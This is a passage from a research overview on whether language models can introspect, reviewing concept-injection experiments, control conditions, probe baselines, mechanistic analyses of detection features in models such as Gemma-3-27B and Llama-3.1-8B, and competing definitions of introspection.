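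Hahami and colleagues used this test on Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose answers to the yes-or-no question had shown no sign of detection. They gave it the same ten sentences each time and varied which one received the injected concept. With an injection at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They searched 77 combinations of layer and strength, but with 500 answers for each, guessing would produce a best score of only about 13 per cent. In a second test, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83 per cent of the time.

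The model is accurate only under narrow conditions. When the injection was made at about layer 8 or later, the model did no better than chance at identifying the affected sentence. A follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), reports an average accuracy over all the layers and strengths tested of 16.8 per cent for the same model and 9.6 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Newer Gemma 4 models did well at comparing injection strengths, reaching at best about 85 per cent for the smallest model and 95 per cent for the largest. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three small and medium-sized models, one of them again Llama-3.1-8B, could locate an injection among ten positions more often than chance, even when the position labels were shuffled.

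Llama-3.1-8B can use information about where an injection occurred, at least when the injection is early and the question asks for a location. The yes-or-no question was misleading in two ways. The model's shift towards "yes" looked like detection until the control showed that it wasn't, and the control result then made the model seem unable to respond to injections at all.

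## What a model that reports an injection has detected

Some models say "yes" more often after an injection, and a general push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain all of it. Gemma-3-27B is the best example so far. But a correct "yes" leaves open what the model has detected, and there are three main readings:

- The model *monitors its own states*. Some part of it represents what is happening in its activations, and the answer comes from there.
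- The model *senses that something is unusual*, without representing that the cause lies in its activations.
- The model *infers the answer from text*, either the prompt or its own reply so far.

Researchers hope to ask models about other internal states, such as goals and uncertainty. A model might be able to answer such questions if it monitors its states, but probably not if it only detects disturbances.

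### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the two large models they tested detect that something happened but not what it was. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection and named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases (3,542 of 4,733), followed by "dog" at 6 per cent. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess for Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 per cent. Qwen seems to be falling back on a default word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word with no injection.

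If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans". But Lederman and Mahowald told the language model that graded the replies to be "extremely lenient", so it may have counted them as correct. The wrong guesses also come only from trials where naming failed, so they can't show how the model found the right word on the other trials.

Two further experiments tried to separate naming from detecting. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply in the standard prompt, "Ok.", with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This never caused a false detection on control trials. On injection trials, it helped naming more than detecting at every layer in both models. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent) and detection by up to 11.4 (from 22.7 to 34.1). Naming and detection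 can therefore improve by different amounts, although putting the answer in the text would make naming easier however the model detects injections.

Qwen still detected injections that stopped before the answer, but it named the concept much less often when they were at layers 50 to 90. There was no significant drop at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald consider detection most credible. Naming was fairly rare there anyway, so a drop would have been harder to see. The timing of the guesses gives some further support. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took about 15 words with an injection at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35, as if it took time for the injection to overcome the default.

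Gemma fits this account less well. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that it wrote the exact injected word in 31.3 per cent of trials when they asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3 per cent when they asked for the first word that came to mind. If injection merely made the word more likely, both prompts should have produced it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because when a model is asked for any word, the injected word has to compete with strong defaults like "apple". Still, Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern under the same test. It reported most injections but named only 3.3 per cent of the concepts, compared with 8.7 per cent when asked for any word. Some models may detect an injection without identifying its content, but this may not describe others.

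### Why two kinds of trial are not enough

In the standard test, the researcher alters the model's activations on every injection trial, which also puts the model in an unusual state. Neither is true on control trials. A model that reports an injection whenever its state is unusual would therefore look like a perfect injection detector. To find out what the model detects, researchers need trials in which its state is unusual for some other reason.

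Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added the missing kind of trial. They began the prompt with a long passage telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must bring it up in every response, but they did not alter the activations. The table shows how a model would answer "did I inject a thought?" under each reading.

| Trial | Monitors for injections | Senses anything unusual | Infers from the prompt |
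| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | no | no | no |
| Concept injected | yes | yes | no |
| Prompt pushes the concept | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows rule out inference from the prompt, because the prompt is the same in both. They can't separate monitoring from sensing something unusual. (Reading the answer from the reply so far is also impossible if the model has to answer with its first token, as it did here.)

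Singh and colleagues first gave models the usual two options. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the standard test, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injections on many of the prompt trials. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the control trials, 10.9 per cent of the injection trials and 48.5 per cent of the prompt trials.

In these experiments, the added passage contains an instruction to mention the concept, and under the question's wording the model may name a concept only if it claims an injection. A model that simply follows instructions would therefore answer "yes". Gemma's injection trials also used layer 8, whereas other researchers found that Gemma detects injections best at layer 37.

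The version with three options avoids the first problem, because a model can name the concept whether it blames an injection or the prompt. With one wording of this test, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows, in per cent:

| Trial | Says "nothing" | Says "injection" | Says "prompt" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Concept injected | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Prompt pushes the concept | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

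On injection trials, Llama was almost as likely to attribute the manipulation to the prompt as to an injection. When it reported any manipulation, it called it an injection 52 per cent of the time on injection trials and 38 per cent of the time on prompt trials. This difference is a weak signal. It came from the layer and strength that gave the best results and varied a lot between concepts. With another wording, Llama was close to chance and mostly answered "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing".

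So these models' reports don't track injections specifically. Singh and colleagues don't conclude from this that the models have no self-monitoring. A system could represent its own states accurately without registering where they came from, and it is also possible to recognise some sign of an injection without any self-monitoring.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similar confusion about sources. Gemma reported the injected concept as an object in a plain grey image on 22.7 per cent of trials, and on 51 per cent when the injection was twice as strong.

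*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between introspection and sensing something unusual. It counts detecting a change inside the model as a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. In one of its tasks, models had to locate an injection among ten words. They rarely picked out the position when the study put the concept in the text instead of injecting it. Injecting random directions of the same strength didn't work either. These models were therefore not responding to just any oddity, although one out-of-place word is a much milder oddity than a passage about an obsession.

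### Labels that the text gives away

In another kind of experiment, models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. The possibility that a model is inferring its answer from the text is a more serious concern here, because each trial has different text.

Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that used short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". Ji-An's team trained a probe to read from a model's activations whether an action was wrong, then split the probe's scores into two groups. They showed the model sentences labeled by group and had it predict the label of a new sentence. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could report on its activations. But the labels largely follow whether the action is wrong, so the model could have learned that rule from the examples.

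To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before training the probe. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but each sentence's activation still determines its label. Accuracy fell nearly to the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

This shows that the original success didn't require access to activations. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks access, because an arbitrary direction in thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from a few hundred examples. A useful comparison would be a probe trained on the activations themselves with the same number of examples. If the probe also failed, the model's failure would be little evidence that it lacks access.

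Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels from the directions along which activations vary most. Singh and colleagues built a baseline that predicted these labels from the input alone, using the average of each sentence's initial word vectors. It matched or beat the model's predictions with the same number of examples.

They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false statements that conflicted with facts they had learned. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is Rome, the model's activations may favour Paris or Rome to varying degrees. The study measured the strength of each answer, sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. A probe that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", and not the rest of the prompt, did at least as well:

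| Model and answer measured | Model's own prediction | Probe on two names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up how common the names are, since models tend to remember facts about famous things better. The table shows that the text contains enough information to explain the models' scores. It doesn't show that the probe is the better predictor, because the probe learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30.

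Plunkett and colleagues (2025) guarded much better against models answering from common sense. They trained two GPT-4o models to make choices for imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for features of things like flats and fridges. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked in a fresh conversation, the models described weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those their choices followed. Guesses by models without this training showed almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result. But the trained models may have learned a fact about their preferences during training and then recalled it, without monitoring any decision.

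### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

Input-only baselines can't explain the injection results, since the injection doesn't change the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation that produces the "yes" in Gemma-3-27B. It approximates the model's MLPs with networks that, like sparse autoencoders, split the computation into many separate features.

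They found two kinds of feature. *Gates* push the answer towards "no". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. *Evidence carriers*, which sit in earlier layers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they switch the gates off. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite", and others to interjections and changes of topic.

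A small example shows why this differs from a push towards "yes". Suppose an injection shifts a single number x, which is normally 0. One carrier responds to positive shifts and another to negative ones, so that

> gate activity = 4 − 2 × |x|, but never below 0

Without an injection, the gate is at 4 and the model says "no". A shift of either 2 or −2 switches the gate off. With a simple push, by contrast, if adding a vector favours "yes", subtracting it must favour "no".

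To test whether detections come from a single push towards "yes", Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference, then its opposite. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts and in 3.2 per cent of pairs of concepts it usually missed. A single push can't produce detections in both directions. A pull towards uncertainty could, since its effect is the same either way, but it can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50 per cent, and the model detected "trees" 97 per cent of the time.

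Interventions on the gates support the view that they play a causal role in detection. When the researchers reset the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without one produced false detections up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Intervening on features that push directly towards "yes" had almost no effect. Resetting the gates reduced the model's ability to name the concept much less. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim of detection, it named the concept 46.2 per cent of the time with the gates reset, down from 57.7.

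*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in the task with ten positions. One group of attention heads influences whether the model reports a position, and another influences which position it reports. When the study copied the first group's outputs from an injection at one position and the second group's from an injection at another, three models named the second group's position on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first group's on 3 to 5 per cent. The study also cautions that Macar and colleagues' features belong to an approximation of the model and may not exactly match the model's computation.

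This kind of evidence can distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. It shows that Gemma's "yes" depends on intermediate steps that respond to the disturbance, and that the injected vector doesn't just push the output towards "yes". It helps less in choosing between monitoring and sensing something unusual, because we would expect features that respond to disturbances and switch off a default in either case. Many of the gates also respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so it would be worth checking whether switching them off changes the answers to unrelated questions too.

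### Where the default "no" comes from

The base version of Gemma, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, reported an injection about as often on control trials (42.3 per cent) as on injection trials (about 40 per cent). The gates' characteristic pattern is also much weaker in this version.

Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage that enables a model to detect injections, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. They found that the decisive stage was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They then ran their own preference training with 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

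| Version of OLMo | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Published version before preference training | −11.5 |
| Published version after preference training | +9.8 |
| Own preference training | +14.4 |
| Same, with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Trained only to imitate the preferred answers | −13.5 |

Preference data from any one subject area was enough to produce the effect, and no particular area was necessary. It would be surprising if pairs of answers on arbitrary subjects taught a model to inspect itself. Perhaps they strengthen its tendency to answer "no" to strange questions by default, and a disturbance can then weaken that tendency. The gates fit that explanation, but Macar and colleagues say they haven't identified how the training produces the effect.

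### Scores that understate or overstate an ability

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations at layer 29 on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on examples covering 400 concepts so that the model would report an injected concept when there was one and deny an injection otherwise. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

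Since the added vector is always the same, it can't carry any information about whether there was an injection, so that information must have come from the rest of the model, whose weights hadn't changed. Adding a constant vector can have such a large effect because it mainly changes answers that are already close to "yes". If the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −2 on injection trials and −12 on control trials, adding 4 to both differences raises detection from 12 to 88 per cent and leaves false positives at about 0.03 per cent. The model's state already differed between the two kinds of trial, but its threshold for saying "yes" was too high for the difference to show in its answers.

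A low detection rate can therefore understate what a model can do after a small change. The trained vector probably does more than move a threshold, because naming also improved and the main gate became less important. Training can also teach a model a new ability, which is why Singh and colleagues exclude specially trained models from their tests. But adding one constant vector can teach a model much less than retraining the whole model can.

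*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* gives an example of a signal that doesn't appear in a model's answer. Eight models could not tell trials with an altered computation from trials without one, with a pooled AUROC of 0.5007. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it reported lower confidence after an intervention, and its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Probes on two models detected the interventions with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy, which shows that the information could be decoded but doesn't show that the models could have used it.

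An evaluation can also underestimate a model's ability. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a base version of OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences had received an injection. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time with a strong injection at layer 0, but only 37.7 per cent of the time at layer 6. Testing only layer 6 could therefore have made the ability look much weaker.

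A linear probe could locate the injection with 99.1 per cent accuracy, which makes the model's high score less impressive. Even in a version of the model with random weights, a probe reached 37.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for shuffled labels. An injection therefore leaves a trace at later positions even if the network has learned nothing, and the trained model may only have learned to read a very obvious trace. Its success at this task is weak evidence that it could report anything harder to read.

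### Does introspection need states about states?

Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection", in its strong sense, for reports that come from internal states that are about other internal states. When a model labels a film review as positive, it reads the answer from its activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's overall size passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, but like a smoke alarm, it would not represent its own processing.

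Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a much less demanding definition. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. This excludes a Gemini model's claim to have read its poem aloud several times, but includes a model's correct estimate of its *temperature*, a setting for how randomly it picks words, even if the model works this out from its own text. The definition matches theories that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

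Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by that standard, someone who wakes up and reads a thermometer would be introspecting about a fever. They argue that introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In their tests, four models almost always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it for them.

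A model that detects an injection satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Whether it also satisfies Song and colleagues' definition depends on which outsider it is compared with. An outsider who sees only the text cannot detect the injection. Rubin and colleagues' probe used little compute and located injections more accurately than the model did, but it had learned from labelled injections. That training may count as special knowledge of the situation, and Song and colleagues exclude outsiders who have such knowledge.

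Lindsey's definition is closer to the strong one. A report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes and not come from reading earlier output. The model must also have registered the fact about its state internally, before or while reporting it. The gates and carriers are reasonable evidence that the model registers something internally. The dispute is over whether they register "my state is abnormal" or are merely in an abnormal state themselves.

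There are good reasons not to require that all introspection involve mental states about other mental states. On some philosophical accounts, people answer "do I believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, not by inspecting a belief. Singh and colleagues accept that such accounts exist and criticize only the stronger claim. Lederman and Mahowald point out that detecting something without identifying its content resembles human introspection as one influential account describes it, with people often making up the details. A definition that current models fail to meet might also exclude much of human self-knowledge.

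The strong definition is also hard to test. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct criterion for it, and when examined closely, any mechanism that represented its own states would consist of features that respond to other features. They suggest looking for three signs instead: the signal responds to the right range of abnormalities, the model uses it for other purposes such as hedging, and the signal can be separated from simpler cues like the size of an activation.

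Gemma's mechanism responds to hundreds of concepts, and Macar and colleagues ruled out the length of the injected vector as an explanation. But Gemma did not respond to random directions of the same strength, which are also abnormal. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's confidence might mean that it uses such a mechanism more widely, or just that the intervention disrupted its answers.

For anyone who wants to rely on models' self-reports, it matters more whether the same mechanism responds to states that no researcher injected. Macar and colleagues call injection a highly artificial setting and say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond it.
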